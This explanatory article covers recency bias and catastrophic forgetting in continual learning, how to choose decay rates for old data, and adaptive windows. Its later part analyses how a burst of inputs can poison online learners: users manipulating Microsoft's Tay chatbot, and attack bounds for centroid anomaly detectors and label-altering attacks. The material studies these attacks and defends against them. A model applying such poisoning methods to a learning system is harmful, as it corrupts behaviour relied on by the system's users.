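# Recency Bias and Temporal Weighting in Continual Learning

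## Why training in sequence favours recent data

Continual learning means training a machine-learning model on data that arrives over time, without retraining it from scratch each time. Developers do this because the world keeps changing after a model is finished. Shops stock new products, fraudsters switch methods, and a language model has no information about events later than its training data. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) give the example of a pedestrian detector that has to work in several countries, although the car gathering its training data can only be in one country at a time. Retraining on all the data would be cleaner, but it is expensive, and as Adel (2025) points out in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, privacy and security rules can make the old data unavailable.

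Training on the new data alone tends to give the newest data more influence on the model than its relevance warrants, which is called recency bias. A burst (many similar inputs arriving in a short time, whether by accident, real change or design) can then alter the model's behaviour on inputs largely unrelated to it. In bad cases the model loses most of some earlier ability, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

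### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers in it, called weights. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a set of examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest), and moves the weights a little the other way:

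new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss on the current batch

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The formula has no term for earlier batches, so what the model learned from them is stored only in the old weights, which the step can change.

Text in a prompt does not change the model's weights and affects the output only while it is in the context. A change to the weights affects the response to every later prompt from every user, and reversing it requires more training or restoring a saved copy.

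### An example with two weights

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned one old case, with input (1, 1) and target 2, and its weights of (1, 1) fit that case exactly. Then a new case arrives with input (1, 0) and target 3. The model predicts 1, which is too low by 2.

The loss is the squared error, so the gradient for each weight is twice the error times that weight's input. Since x₂ is 0 in the new case, the gradient for w₂ is also 0, and training on that case changes only w₁. With a learning rate of 0.25, w₁ goes from 1 to 2, 2.5 and 2.75, and approaches 3. The weights end at (3, 1), which gives the correct prediction for the new case. The prediction for the old case is now 3 + 1 = 4, double its target.

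The model could have fitted both cases with the weights (3, −1), since 3 − 1 = 2 and 3 + 0 = 3. It stopped fitting the old case because none of the later training steps used it.

Evron and colleagues analysed this kind of model, a linear one with more weights than any single task needs. They use the fact that gradient descent, run until it converges, stops at the nearest weights that fit the current task. From (1, 1), the point (3, 1) is 2 units away and (3, −1) is about 2.8 units away, so training stops at (3, 1). When a task consists of one example x with target y, the whole of training on it amounts to a single jump:

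new w = old w + (y − prediction) × x / ‖x‖²

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared inputs. Applying this rule to the two cases in turn gives the following.

| Case just trained on | Weights | Prediction for old case (target 2) | Prediction for new case (target 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| New | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| Old | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| New | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Old | (2.5, −0.5) | 2 | 2.5 |
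| New | (3, −0.5) | 2.5 | 3 |

After each visit to the new case, the error on the old one is half what it was after the previous visit, and the weights approach (3, −1). Evron and colleagues prove more generally that if some set of weights fits all the tasks, repeating the tasks, in a fixed cycle or at random, drives forgetting to zero. There is no such guarantee if the model trains on each task only once, and they construct sequences after which it has forgotten nearly as much as possible.

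How much the model forgets in a single pass depends on the angle between the old and new inputs. A new case at right angles to the old one, such as (1, −1), would not have changed the old prediction. A new case pointing the same way as the old one also causes no forgetting, provided the two agree. Forgetting is greatest at 45 degrees, the angle between (1, 1) and (1, 0). These results are for linear models with noise-free targets, so I wouldn't rely on the exact angle for a real network. However, Evron and colleagues cite experiments on deep networks that also found little forgetting between very similar or very different tasks.

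A learner that tracked its uncertainty would avoid the problem. In Bayesian updating, which Adel compares with continual learning, the belief about the weights after one dataset becomes the starting belief for the next. The final belief is a product with one factor per dataset, so the order of the datasets does not matter. In the example, the old case would establish only that w₁ + w₂ = 2. The new case would then establish that w₁ = 3, so w₂ = −1. Gradient descent keeps only the point (1, 1), with no record that the old case determined the sum of the weights but not their individual values. The exact Bayesian calculation is infeasible for large networks, so practical methods approximate it.

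### The first demonstrations

French's 1999 review of the first decade of research, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, credits two papers with drawing attention to the problem. In one of them, McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a small network on the 17 "ones" addition facts (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 "twos" facts and kept testing it on the ones. Correct answers on the ones fell to 20% within one to five learning trials, to 1% after five more, and to zero by 15 trials.

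McCloskey and Cohen compared their network's forgetting with that of people. In 1959, Barnes and Underwood asked people to learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then to learn the same syllables with different adjectives. People forgot the first pairs gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a version of the same task, it forgot them abruptly, although it learned both lists when trained on them together.

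Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, gave networks standard recognition tests, in which they study items one after another and are then tested on what they have retained. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. More learning did not steadily improve their ability to tell studied items from new ones, and sometimes made it worse. French traces the forgetting to the single set of shared weights. Sharing weights lets a network generalise from one item to another, but it also means that a change made for one item disturbs the rest.

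Those networks were tiny, but the effect also appears in larger ones. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that a language model recalled 61.2% of 3,000 facts after training on all of them at once, but only 12.6% after training on the same facts as a sequence of six tasks. Drawing half of each task's training material from earlier tasks, a form of replay, raised recall to 31.0%. This is one model under an unusual updating scheme, so the percentages may differ for other models. The gap between joint and sequential training is still hard to attribute to anything but the sequence, because both runs used the same facts, training settings and random seed.

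### Measuring forgetting

The usual measure of forgetting on a task, defined in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018), is the model's best earlier accuracy on that task minus its current accuracy. Accuracy is measured on a held-out set, which is a set of examples kept out of training. Suppose accuracy on the first task is 0.7 after training on that task, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after three more tasks. Forgetting is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An older measure, backward transfer, starts from the accuracy right after training on the task itself, so it would give a loss of 0.2 and leave out the 0.1 gained from training on the second task. Averaging forgetting over all earlier tasks gives one figure for the model.

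Taking the maximum tends to overstate forgetting, because test scores are noisy and the highest of many is usually a lucky one. A model that developers test often will therefore appear to have forgotten a little even if nothing has changed. The average can also hide a collapse on one task if the model does well on twenty others.

A network's accuracy on old material can fall even when it still holds much of the information it learned. French describes a "savings" test, which measures how long a network needs to relearn the old material. Networks that scored zero often relearned it very fast, though later work found cases of more severe loss. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports training a simple linear model on the internal activations (the numbers passed between layers) of image classifiers that had forgotten an earlier task. For two of the network types, the linear model's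 accuracy was within about one percentage point of the classifier's accuracy before forgetting. The earlier layers still held much of the information the classifiers needed, but the later layers no longer used it properly. A model in this state is much easier to repair than one that has lost the information.

### Where the recency comes from

Recency gets into a model by three routes, and they need different remedies.

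A developer can deliberately favour recent data by weighting examples explicitly by age. The simplest way is to use a decay factor, a number below 1 that multiplies an old example's weight at each step. The developer can then work out how fast the weight of old data shrinks.

The order of gradient steps matters even when every example has the same weight. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, ask how the final model would differ if one example had been missing from the step that used it. To a first approximation, every later step multiplies that example's contribution by (I − ηH), where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate, and H describes how sharply the loss on that step's batch curves in each direction. If η times the curvature is 0.1 in some direction, one step keeps 90% of the earlier contribution, and fifty steps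 keep about 0.5%. In directions where the later data has no curvature, the contribution does not shrink. The two-weight model shows both effects, since training on (1, 0) overwrote w₁ and left w₂ at 1.

Later data mostly displaces earlier data that resembles it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a text on quantum computing, which keeps its influence unless many later texts cover the same subject. Displacement is most extreme when many texts on one subject arrive in a burst.

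Data seen early in training can also have a strong influence. Wang and colleagues estimated influence across the training of Pythia-410M, a small language model, on a sample of a large text collection. Influence was high for a very short period at the start, lowest during a long middle stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. In a practical test, choosing good batches only during the early and late periods, less than half of the run, helped about as much as choosing them throughout.

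Training order also leaves a trace in the model's activations that is hard to remove. *Fresh in memory* (2025) further trained (fine-tuned) a language model in six stages, each on a different smaller dataset, and found a direction in its activations along which the datasets lined up in training order. Thirty more passes over all the data mixed together did not erase the pattern. The direction partly reflects the amount of training, since a stage with 15 passes instead of 5 looked "more recent". This trace is also weaker evidence of recency bias than a change in the model's answers would be.

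The remaining cause of recency bias is that the current batch contains too few old examples, which shuffling does not fix. If 1% of the training stream is old material, thoroughly mixed in, and each batch holds 32 examples, about 72% of batches contain no old examples. In such steps, the change that lowers the loss on the new task can raise it on the old one, which Zhu and Jin (2026) describe as conflicting gradients in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*.

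Scarcity of old data mainly slows learning if some set of weights fits all the data, but it determines the result if old and new data disagree. Suppose the same input has target 2 in 5% of examples and target 3 in the other 95%. Training on squared error will settle at 2.95. That is a good answer if the correct target has changed to 3, and a bad one if the 95% came from a burst that will be over next week. The training procedure cannot distinguish these cases.

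### Stability and plasticity

Stability is a model's ability to keep what it learned, and plasticity is its ability to learn something new. Increasing one usually reduces the other. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) measured this trade-off in simulated networks of adjustable resistors, trained on one task and then on another with a penalty for moving away from the old settings. On average across 20 random networks, a stronger penalty reduced forgetting of the first task but worsened the fit to the second. A refined penalty, which used gradients to hold some settings more firmly than others, strengthened both effects.

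Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, treat catastrophic forgetting and entrenchment as opposite ends of one scale. In entrenchment, early learning becomes so fixed that the network can barely learn anything later. The researchers could move a network along this scale by changing one setting, a small constant that keeps error signals from vanishing in units whose output is close to 0 or 1. Without the constant, there was much less catastrophic forgetting, and items learned early kept an advantage that disappeared when the constant was set to 0.1.

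The opposite failure in modern networks is loss of plasticity, a decline in the ability to learn new things after long training. Chaudhry and colleagues measure the difficulty of learning a single new task, which they call intransigence. They take the accuracy on that task of a reference model trained on all the data together and subtract the accuracy of the model trained in sequence.

Early data can also impair later learning, an effect known as primacy bias. Harwani and Zheng (2026) study it in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*. They first trained image classifiers either on the real task or on images with random labels, then gave both groups the same long second phase, mostly on the real task. Small networks that started on random labels remained worse at the real task than those that started on it, even though they were large enough to learn it. The gap almost vanished in wide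 networks.

Harwani and Zheng found a similar penalty in language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended with a higher loss on English than models trained on English from the start. This comparison is less well controlled, because the English-first models also trained on far more English overall. Harwani and Zheng argue that each phase was long enough for learning largely to level off, in which case the extra English should have made little difference.

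## Choosing how quickly old data loses weight

A developer who weights data by age has to decide how fast the weight should fall. If it falls too slowly, the model keeps describing conditions that have changed. If it falls too fast, the model depends on so few data points that noise and bursts easily change its estimates. The trade-off is easiest to work out for a model that estimates a single number, such as the average size of a card payment, from a stream of data points.

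### Three ways to average a stream

*Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection* (Schneider, Ertel and Ramos, 2016) gives three update rules for a program that detects anomalies by comparing each new data point with an average of earlier ones. In the table, m is the estimate, x is the newest point, and t is the number of points so far.

| Method | Update | Weight of past data |
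| --- | --- | --- |
| Running mean | new m = old m + (x − old m) / t | Equal for all points |
| Sliding window of n points | new m = old m + (x − x from n steps ago) / n | Equal for the last n points, zero for the rest |
| Exponential decay | new m = old m + (1 − λ)(x − old m) | Shrinks by the factor λ at each step |

The running mean equals the average of all the data so far, so it is the best of the three if nothing ever changes. It adapts slowly to change, because after 10,000 points each new one closes only about a ten-thousandth of the gap between the estimate and the data.

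A sliding window adapts, but its estimate can jump when an old point drops out. Suppose one payment of 10,000 enters a window of 100 small payments. The estimate rises by about 100 when that payment arrives and falls by about 100 when it leaves, even if the newest payment is typical. The program also has to store the last n points. Exponential decay avoids both problems by replacing the shrinking factor 1/t with a constant, so old points fade gradually and the program stores only the current estimate.

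### What a decay factor implies

Under exponential decay, the newest point has weight 1 and a point that arrived k steps earlier has weight λᵏ. The weights of a long stream add up to 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1−λ), which is the effective window. The half-life, the number of steps it takes a weight to halve, is ln 0.5 / ln λ, or about 0.69/(1−λ). For λ = 0.99, the effective window is 100 points and the half-life is about 69 steps.

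The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted points whose average would be as noisy as the decayed average. It equals the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which is (1+λ)/(1−λ) for exponential decay. For λ = 0.99 that is 199, nearly twice the effective window, because the many old points with small weights still help average out noise. Schreiber (2026), in *Incremental Roseland*, distinguishes the two numbers because the effective window determines how far the estimate lags behind a change, while the effective sample size determines how noisy it is.

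Schreiber's method, which maintains a low-dimensional map of a data stream, also shows how easily a developer can misread a "forgetting factor". Each new batch multiplies the stored values by a factor such as 0.95. The calculation then squares those values, so each batch multiplies the weight of old data by 0.95², or 0.9025. With batches of 5,000 points, the effective window is about 51,000 points, rather than the 100,000 a developer would get by treating 0.95 as the weight.

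The last b points together receive 1 − λᵇ of the total weight. With λ = 0.99, a burst of 50 points at the end of the data therefore receives about 39.5% of the weight, compared with 0.5% in a running mean over 10,000 points. If ordinary points average 100 and the burst averages 200, the decayed estimate rises to about 139.5 and the running mean to 100.5.

The burst's share then fades as ordinary data returns. After k more points it is λᵏ(1 − λᵇ) under decay.

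| Ordinary points since the burst | Decay, λ = 0.99 | Sliding window of 100 | Running mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 39.5% | 50% | 0.50% |
| 50 | 23.9% | 50% | 0.50% |
| 100 | 14.5% | 0% | 0.50% |
| 200 | 5.3% | 0% | 0.49% |
| 500 | 0.26% | 0% | 0.48% |

After about 440 ordinary points, the burst has less weight under decay than in the running mean, where its share takes another 10,000 points to halve. A model with fast decay is therefore easily disturbed but recovers quickly. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model does before it recovers.

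### Gradient descent as a decay scheme

A developer can choose a decay factor without meaning to. Take a model with one weight w that estimates a mean, and let the loss on a data point x be half the squared error, ½(w − x)². The gradient is w − x, so one step of gradient descent gives

new w = w − η(w − x) = (1 − η)w + ηx

This is exponential decay with λ = 1 − η, so training on a stream with a constant step size of η = 0.01 gives a burst of 50 points 39.5% of the total weight, the same as before.

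Setting the step size to 1/t turns the same formula into the running mean. The first point enters with weight 1, and later steps multiply that weight by ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on, which leaves 1/t after t points. Each later point enters with a smaller weight but shrinks over fewer steps, and it also ends at 1/t.

With a constant step of η = 0.01, the arbitrary starting value still holds 37% of the weight after 100 points. A developer can avoid this by using a step of 1/t for the first 100 points and the constant step after that. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, prove a related result for the wider class of strongly convex problems. When drift is small relative to noise, starting with large steps and lowering them in stages to the best constant value reaches the achievable accuracy sooner than using that value throughout.

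The match with decay is only partial in a neural network, because in Wang and colleagues' approximation an example's contribution shrinks faster in directions where the loss curves more sharply. With η = 0.01, the effective window is 10 steps in a direction with curvature 10, and 10,000 steps in a direction with curvature 0.01. One learning rate therefore produces many rates of forgetting, which change with the curvature. If each step uses a batch, decay also happens once per batch, so a burst that fits inside one large batch affects only one step.

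There is a closer parallel in AdamW, a common method for training language models. Its weight decay shrinks all the network's weights (its parameters, not the weights given to data) slightly towards zero at each step. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) shows that the network's weights are therefore an exponentially decaying average of past updates, with a memory of roughly 1 / (learning rate × weight-decay coefficient) steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a coefficient of 0.1, the usual value for language models, that is about 33,000 steps.

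Developers usually change the learning rate during training. *Straight to Zero* (2025) points out that the weight of an early update then depends on all the learning rates since that update, rather than on the current rate alone. The same is true of the 1/t step. Lowering the rate towards zero gives the last updates less weight and makes earlier ones fade more slowly.

An average of updates differs from an average of data because each update depends on the weights at the time it was computed. Later updates may build on what an early example taught, or cancel it within a few steps. The 33,000 steps therefore describe how long an update stays in the weights, and only loosely how long it affects the model's answers. A higher learning rate still generally speeds up both learning and forgetting, and a constant rate never stops the forgetting. Momentum also brings in old data, because it steers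 each step by a running average of recent gradients. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026) analyses how this can be a disadvantage when the target moves.

### Matching the rate to the drift

How fast old data should fade depends on how fast it goes out of date. Concept drift is a lasting change in the data or in the relation the model must predict. In the single-number model, suppose the true value moves by a random amount with variance q before each data point arrives, and the data point equals the true value plus independent noise with variance σ². Write α for 1 − λ, the weight of the newest point in the average. The error of the estimate then follows the rule

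new error = (1 − α)(old error − drift) + α × noise

The old error, the drift and the noise are independent, so their variances add. Once the variance of the error, V, has settled, it satisfies V = (1 − α)²(V + q) + α²σ². For small α the solution is approximately

V ≈ ασ²/2 + q/(2α)

The noise error, ασ²/2, is σ² divided by the effective sample size. The lag error, q/(2α), comes from averaging over out-of-date values. Faster forgetting raises the noise error and lowers the lag error. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at α = √q/σ.

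With σ = 1 and √q = 0.01, the best α is 0.01, so λ = 0.99. The squared error is then 0.01, so the estimate is typically off by about 0.1, compared with 1 for a single data point.

| α | Effective window | Noise error | Lag error | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0505 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |
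| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.0505 |

Missing the best α by a factor of two adds 25% to the squared error, and missing it by a factor of ten makes the error five times as large. A developer therefore needs only a rough idea of q and σ. The trade-off has the same shape in regression models with several weights. *Distribution-Free One-Pass Learning* (Zhao and Zhou, 2017) proves an error bound for decayed least squares with one term that grows with α and another that shrinks.

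The formula depends on two assumptions that often fail, the first being that the drift has no direction. Random movements partly cancel, but if the value rises by 0.01 at every step, the estimate lags behind it by about 0.01/α. With α = 0.01, the lag is 1, as large as the noise in a single data point. The squared lag is now 0.0001/α², and the best α is about 0.074, an effective window of only 14 points. Cutler and colleagues' general bound also has this form, with a best step that grows as the cube root of the squared drift divided by the noise variance. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, proves that in a simple model, over a certain range of drift, no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor, even if it can see future data. It therefore helps to check whether past changes tended to continue or reverse before choosing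 α.

The second assumption is that the noise in successive points is independent. In a burst, many errors point the same way, so averaging them removes much less of the noise. Khodadadian's analysis also covers correlated noise. If the correlation between one error and the next is 0.9 and decays geometrically with the gap between them, the noise term can grow by a factor of up to (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19. In the example with random drift, the best α then falls by a factor of about √19, and the effective window grows from 100 to about 436 points. The longer window makes sense if the noise is always correlated. If a burst comes only once a year, the longer window would add lag every day, so it is usually better to limit the burst's effect directly.

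If the drift rate is unknown, a developer can run several estimates with different rates side by side and combine them. Khodadadian gives a method whose total expected squared error is at most that of the best estimate in the set plus a penalty that grows only with the logarithm of the number of estimates. To compare the estimates, the method needs extra, unbiased observations of the target. Schreiber suggests a simpler approach, which is to tune the rate on held-out recent batches. If those batches come from a burst, however, the tuning will favour forgetting old data too quickly.

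### How the rule fares in experiments

In *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error*, Zaidi, Webb and colleagues (2018) tested the link between drift and forgetting on artificial streams whose drift they controlled. Each stream had 5,000 data points with 200 yes/no attributes, half of which were noise. They compared three related classifiers of increasing complexity, using windows of 20, 50 and 500 points and decay factors of about 0.86, 0.95 and 0.995. They tested each classifier on every data point before training it on that point.

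At medium drift, the middle window and the middle decay factor gave the lowest error. Under fast drift, the simplest classifier did best with the fastest forgetting, as the theory predicts, but the two more complex classifiers did better with slower forgetting. Zaidi and colleagues explain that these two could not track the fast-changing relationships at any setting, so a longer window helped them only with the few relationships that stayed fixed. A developer who finds that slow forgetting gives the lowest error in a test should therefore check whether the model is tracking the drift at all.

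The best classifier also depended on how fast the data drifted. Under fast drift, with each classifier using its best decay factor, the simplest had an error of 18.6% and the most complex had 40.8%. Under slow drift, their errors were 2.9% and 1.5%, respectively. Fast forgetting leaves little data to learn from, and complex models need more data. These were small count-based classifiers, so the percentages won't transfer to neural networks.

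### Decay per item and decay per day

In the formulas so far, old data loses weight each time a new data point arrives, so it loses weight faster on days with more data. A developer can instead apply the decay once a day and give all of that day's data points the same weight.

If a normal day brings 1,000 items and the daily decay factor is 0.9, earlier days hold a total weight of 1,000 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 9,000, and a normal day holds 10% of the total. If today brings 10,000 items instead, it holds 10,000/19,000, or 52.6%. Per-item decay makes this imbalance worse. A per-item factor of 0.9^(1/1000), about 0.9999, matches the daily factor on normal days but gives today 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65.1%, of the total weight.

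Switching to daily decay therefore helps only a little, while capping each day's total weight helps much more. If the developer caps today's weight at 1,000, the total for a normal day, either by giving each item a weight of 0.1 or by drawing 1,000 items at random, today holds 10% of the total weight. Without the cap, the busy day's share takes 21 more normal days to fall to 10%.

The cap should only reduce a day's total weight, never increase it. Scaling a quiet day of 100 items up to 1,000 would give each item ten times its usual weight, so a handful of odd inputs could move the model. A cap also slows adaptation to real events. If a product recall produces 10,000 genuine complaints, the model adapts no faster than it would to an ordinary day's complaints. A daily cap doesn't stop a two-week flood, which would hold 77% of the weight by the end. It also doesn't limit how extreme the items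 are or how many come from one source, which matters most when someone produces the burst deliberately.

### Windows that adjust themselves

Schneider and colleagues call a fixed window or a fixed decay factor "blind" adaptation, because the rate of forgetting stays the same whatever happens in the stream. The alternative is to forget faster once the data appears to have changed, as in ADWIN (adaptive windowing), a widely used method that Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007.

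ADWIN keeps a window of recent data points and checks the possible ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it drops points from the old end until no such split remains. For values between 0 and 1, the basic version uses the threshold

√( ½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) )

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of points in the two parts, n is their total, and δ controls the rate of false alarms. While the stream is steady the window keeps growing, and the estimate behaves like a running mean. After a change the window shrinks, so the developer does not have to guess the drift rate in advance.

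ADWIN's weakness appears when the change is a burst. For example, a window might hold 1,000 points that average 0.2, with δ = 0.05, when points that average 0.8 start to arrive. If the averages come out at exactly those values, the difference of 0.6 first exceeds the threshold at the 16th new point, and ADWIN cuts the 1,000 older points to 44. By the 50th new point, only 15 of the older points remain and the burst makes up 77% of the window, compared with less than 5% if the window had kept every point.

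When normal data returns, ADWIN can discard the burst in the same way, but it cannot recover the 985 ordinary points it already discarded. Like ordinary training, ADWIN's test cannot distinguish a lasting change from a temporary burst without later data.

*Efficient data stream classification via probabilistic adaptive windows* (Bifet, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2013) partly addresses this with a window that includes some older examples along with the most recent ones, so information about earlier conditions survives a change. A developer can also store the dropped data, or a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) from before the data was dropped, until the change has lasted for some time.

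### Economic models after March 2020

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic gave economic forecasters a short burst of extreme data with no malicious cause. In April 2020, US unemployment rose by about 10 percentage points to 14.7%, roughly a hundred times its typical monthly change. In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) examined the effect on vector autoregressions, which predict several economic series from the recent values of all of them. Their data covered the 378 months from December 1988 to May 2020, of which March, April and May 2020 were only three.

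Treating those three months as ordinary data made the model's estimated responses to a rise in unemployment explosive and its forecasts unreasonable. The three months held less than 1% of the weight, but Lenza and Primiceri estimate that the shocks in them were about 17, 70 and 20 times their normal size. Under a model fitted to normal times, those months would account for roughly 94% of the total squared error in the sample. Although giving all data equal weight protects a model well against a burst of ordinary-sized values, it offers little protection against values this extreme.

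Lenza and Primiceri estimated a scale factor for each of the three months and divided that month's data by it. Dividing April's data by 70 cuts its weight in a squared-error fit to about 1/4,900 of normal, so April has as much influence as an ordinary month. The resulting estimates were very similar to those from data that ended in February. Unlike ADWIN, the method relies on knowing from outside the data exactly when the disruption began.

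Dropping the three months gave nearly the same estimates with less work, but the forecast ranges were too narrow because the model was estimated without data on such large shocks. In 2020 Lenza and Primiceri wrote that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they softened this to "may underestimate uncertainty".

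Other economists were more willing to discard the data. According to Cascaldi-Garcia's *Pandemic Priors*, Schorfheide and Song (2020) recommended excluding March to June 2020 because forecasts made after the extreme months were about as good as those made before the pandemic. Cascaldi-Garcia's method uses the data to determine how much of the pandemic signal to keep. In a test on real data, the best setting removed most, but not all, of the signal.

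## Limiting how far a burst of inputs can move the model

The pandemic months were extreme by accident, but people can also produce a burst deliberately and tailor it to the model they want to change. A developer who trains on data from the public therefore has to plan for the worst inputs the admission rules let through, as well as typical ones.

### Microsoft's Tay

A common example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, it was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft first described Tay as a machine learning project and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Ingram, 2016). A Microsoft spokesperson also blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (eWeek, *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised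 for the tweets (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

None of this shows that Tay's weights changed. According to the AI Incident Database, many of the offensive tweets exploited a "repeat after me" capability, which requires no learning, and the public does not know whether Microsoft had built it in. Tay might also have stored users' phrases for later use, or trained on them. A filter on outputs would catch repeated insults, but limits on training data help only if the system trains on what users write. Tay is therefore good evidence that hostile users can change a public system's output within hours, but weak evidence about recency bias. Measuring how far a burst can move a model requires a system with a known update rule.

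### A detector that learns an average

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed one of the simplest such systems, a network intrusion detector. It keeps the average of the data it has accepted and accepts a new point if that point lies within a fixed distance of the average. Each accepted point then becomes part of the average. An attacker wants to shift the average until the detector accepts an input that it should have flagged. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector's exact state and can add data but cannot alter stored data.

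An accepted point is at most one radius from the current average. If the average covers N points including the new one, the new point can move it by at most 1/N of a radius. Suppose the detector starts with 1,000 ordinary points and never forgets any, and the sender then supplies all the new data. After i new points the shift, in radii, is at most

1/1001 + 1/1002 + … + 1/(1000 + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/1000)

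A shift of one radius therefore takes about 1000 × (e − 1), or 1,718 points. A shift of three radii takes about 1000 × (e³ − 1), or 19,086 points, because each point the sender adds makes the average harder to move. Nelson and Joseph had already found this exponential growth in 2006, a result that Kloft and Laskov call "surprisingly optimistic".

This protection disappears once the detector discounts or drops old points. In Kloft and Laskov's main version with a fixed window of 1,000 points, each new point replaces one that has the current average value, which is equivalent to exponential decay with λ = 0.999. Because N stays at 1,000, a shift of one radius takes 1,000 points and a shift of three radii takes 3,000. The average shifts faster in a sliding window that drops its oldest point, because the first points dropped lie near the original average and each replacement therefore moves the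 average by more than a thousandth of a radius.

| Shift of the average | Points needed if nothing is forgotten | Decay, λ = 0.999 | Sliding window of 1,000 (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 | 170 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 | 690 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 | 1,670 |

Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the stored point most similar to the new one, which keeps the stored data more varied. In simulations, the shift still grew in proportion to the number of points.

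The length of the memory makes little difference for small shifts. Even a small shift may let a harmful input through, because the input may lie just outside the boundary, as it did in Kloft and Laskov's tests on real traffic.

### When the sender supplies only part of the data

A sender usually has to compete with ordinary data, which pulls the average back. Let ν be the sender's share of the inputs and D the current shift in radii, and suppose that ordinary inputs still average out at the original centre. With a window of n points under decay, an input from the sender moves the average at most 1/n further out. An ordinary input moves it back by D/n on average. The expected change per input is therefore at most

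(ν − (1 − ν)D) / n

This is zero when D = ν/(1 − ν). However long the sender continues, the shift settles at about 0.05 radii for ν = 5%, 0.25 radii for ν = 20%, and one radius for ν = 50%.

The window length n affects how quickly the average reaches that limit, but not the limit itself. With ν = 5%, the average covers half the distance in about 730 inputs if n is 1,000, and in about 73,000 if n is 100,000. A longer window therefore protects well against a short burst, but poorly against someone who keeps sending inputs for months.

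The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every ordinary input, even after the average has moved. In practice some ordinary inputs would then fall outside the boundary. The detector would reject them, which would raise the sender's share of the accepted data. Kloft and Laskov therefore add an alarm. If the detector rejects more than a fraction f of ordinary inputs, the system loads a safe earlier state and temporarily stops learning. The limit on the expected shift becomes

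(ν + f(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − f))

With ν = 5% and f = 0.5%, that is 0.058 radii instead of 0.053, so the looser assumption makes little difference. The alarm's drawback is that concept drift also makes the detector reject more ordinary inputs, so learning would stop just when the model needed to adapt.

A developer can get a stronger guarantee by measuring the radius from a fixed centre instead of the moving average. The same calculation then limits the shift to ν radii, so even a sender who supplied every input could move the average by only one radius. But the detector also couldn't follow a real change further than that.

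### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their analysis on 2,950 web requests recorded at a German research institute and on 20 kinds of attack. In their first test, the attacker controlled all new data sent to a detector trained on 250 requests. The attacks succeeded after a number of replacements equal to no more than 35% of the initial training set's size.

They then asked what share of the traffic a sender would need when ordinary requests kept arriving. The attacks lay a distance D of between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. Solving the limit for the sender's share gives D/(1 + D), or 5.5% to 15.2% for these attacks. In simulation, one attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2% failed at a share of 14% and succeeded at 16%.

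The formula was therefore accurate for this detector, though the traffic came from a single site. A threshold of 5.5% is more reassuring for a busy site than for a quiet one, because producing that share of the traffic to a very popular service is expensive, while on a quiet site it might take a few dozen requests a day.

### A sudden fall in accuracy

A classifier trained by gradient descent has no acceptance radius, but a similar balance develops between correct and altered data. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied an attacker who moves the labels in each batch part of the way from the correct answer towards a chosen target. The attacker weighs progress against a cost that rises with the square of the alteration. The constant C sets the size of that cost, so a high C means a weak attack. For a linear model with very large batches, they prove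 that the weights settle at

correct weights + d × (target weights − correct weights), where d = 1/(1 + C)

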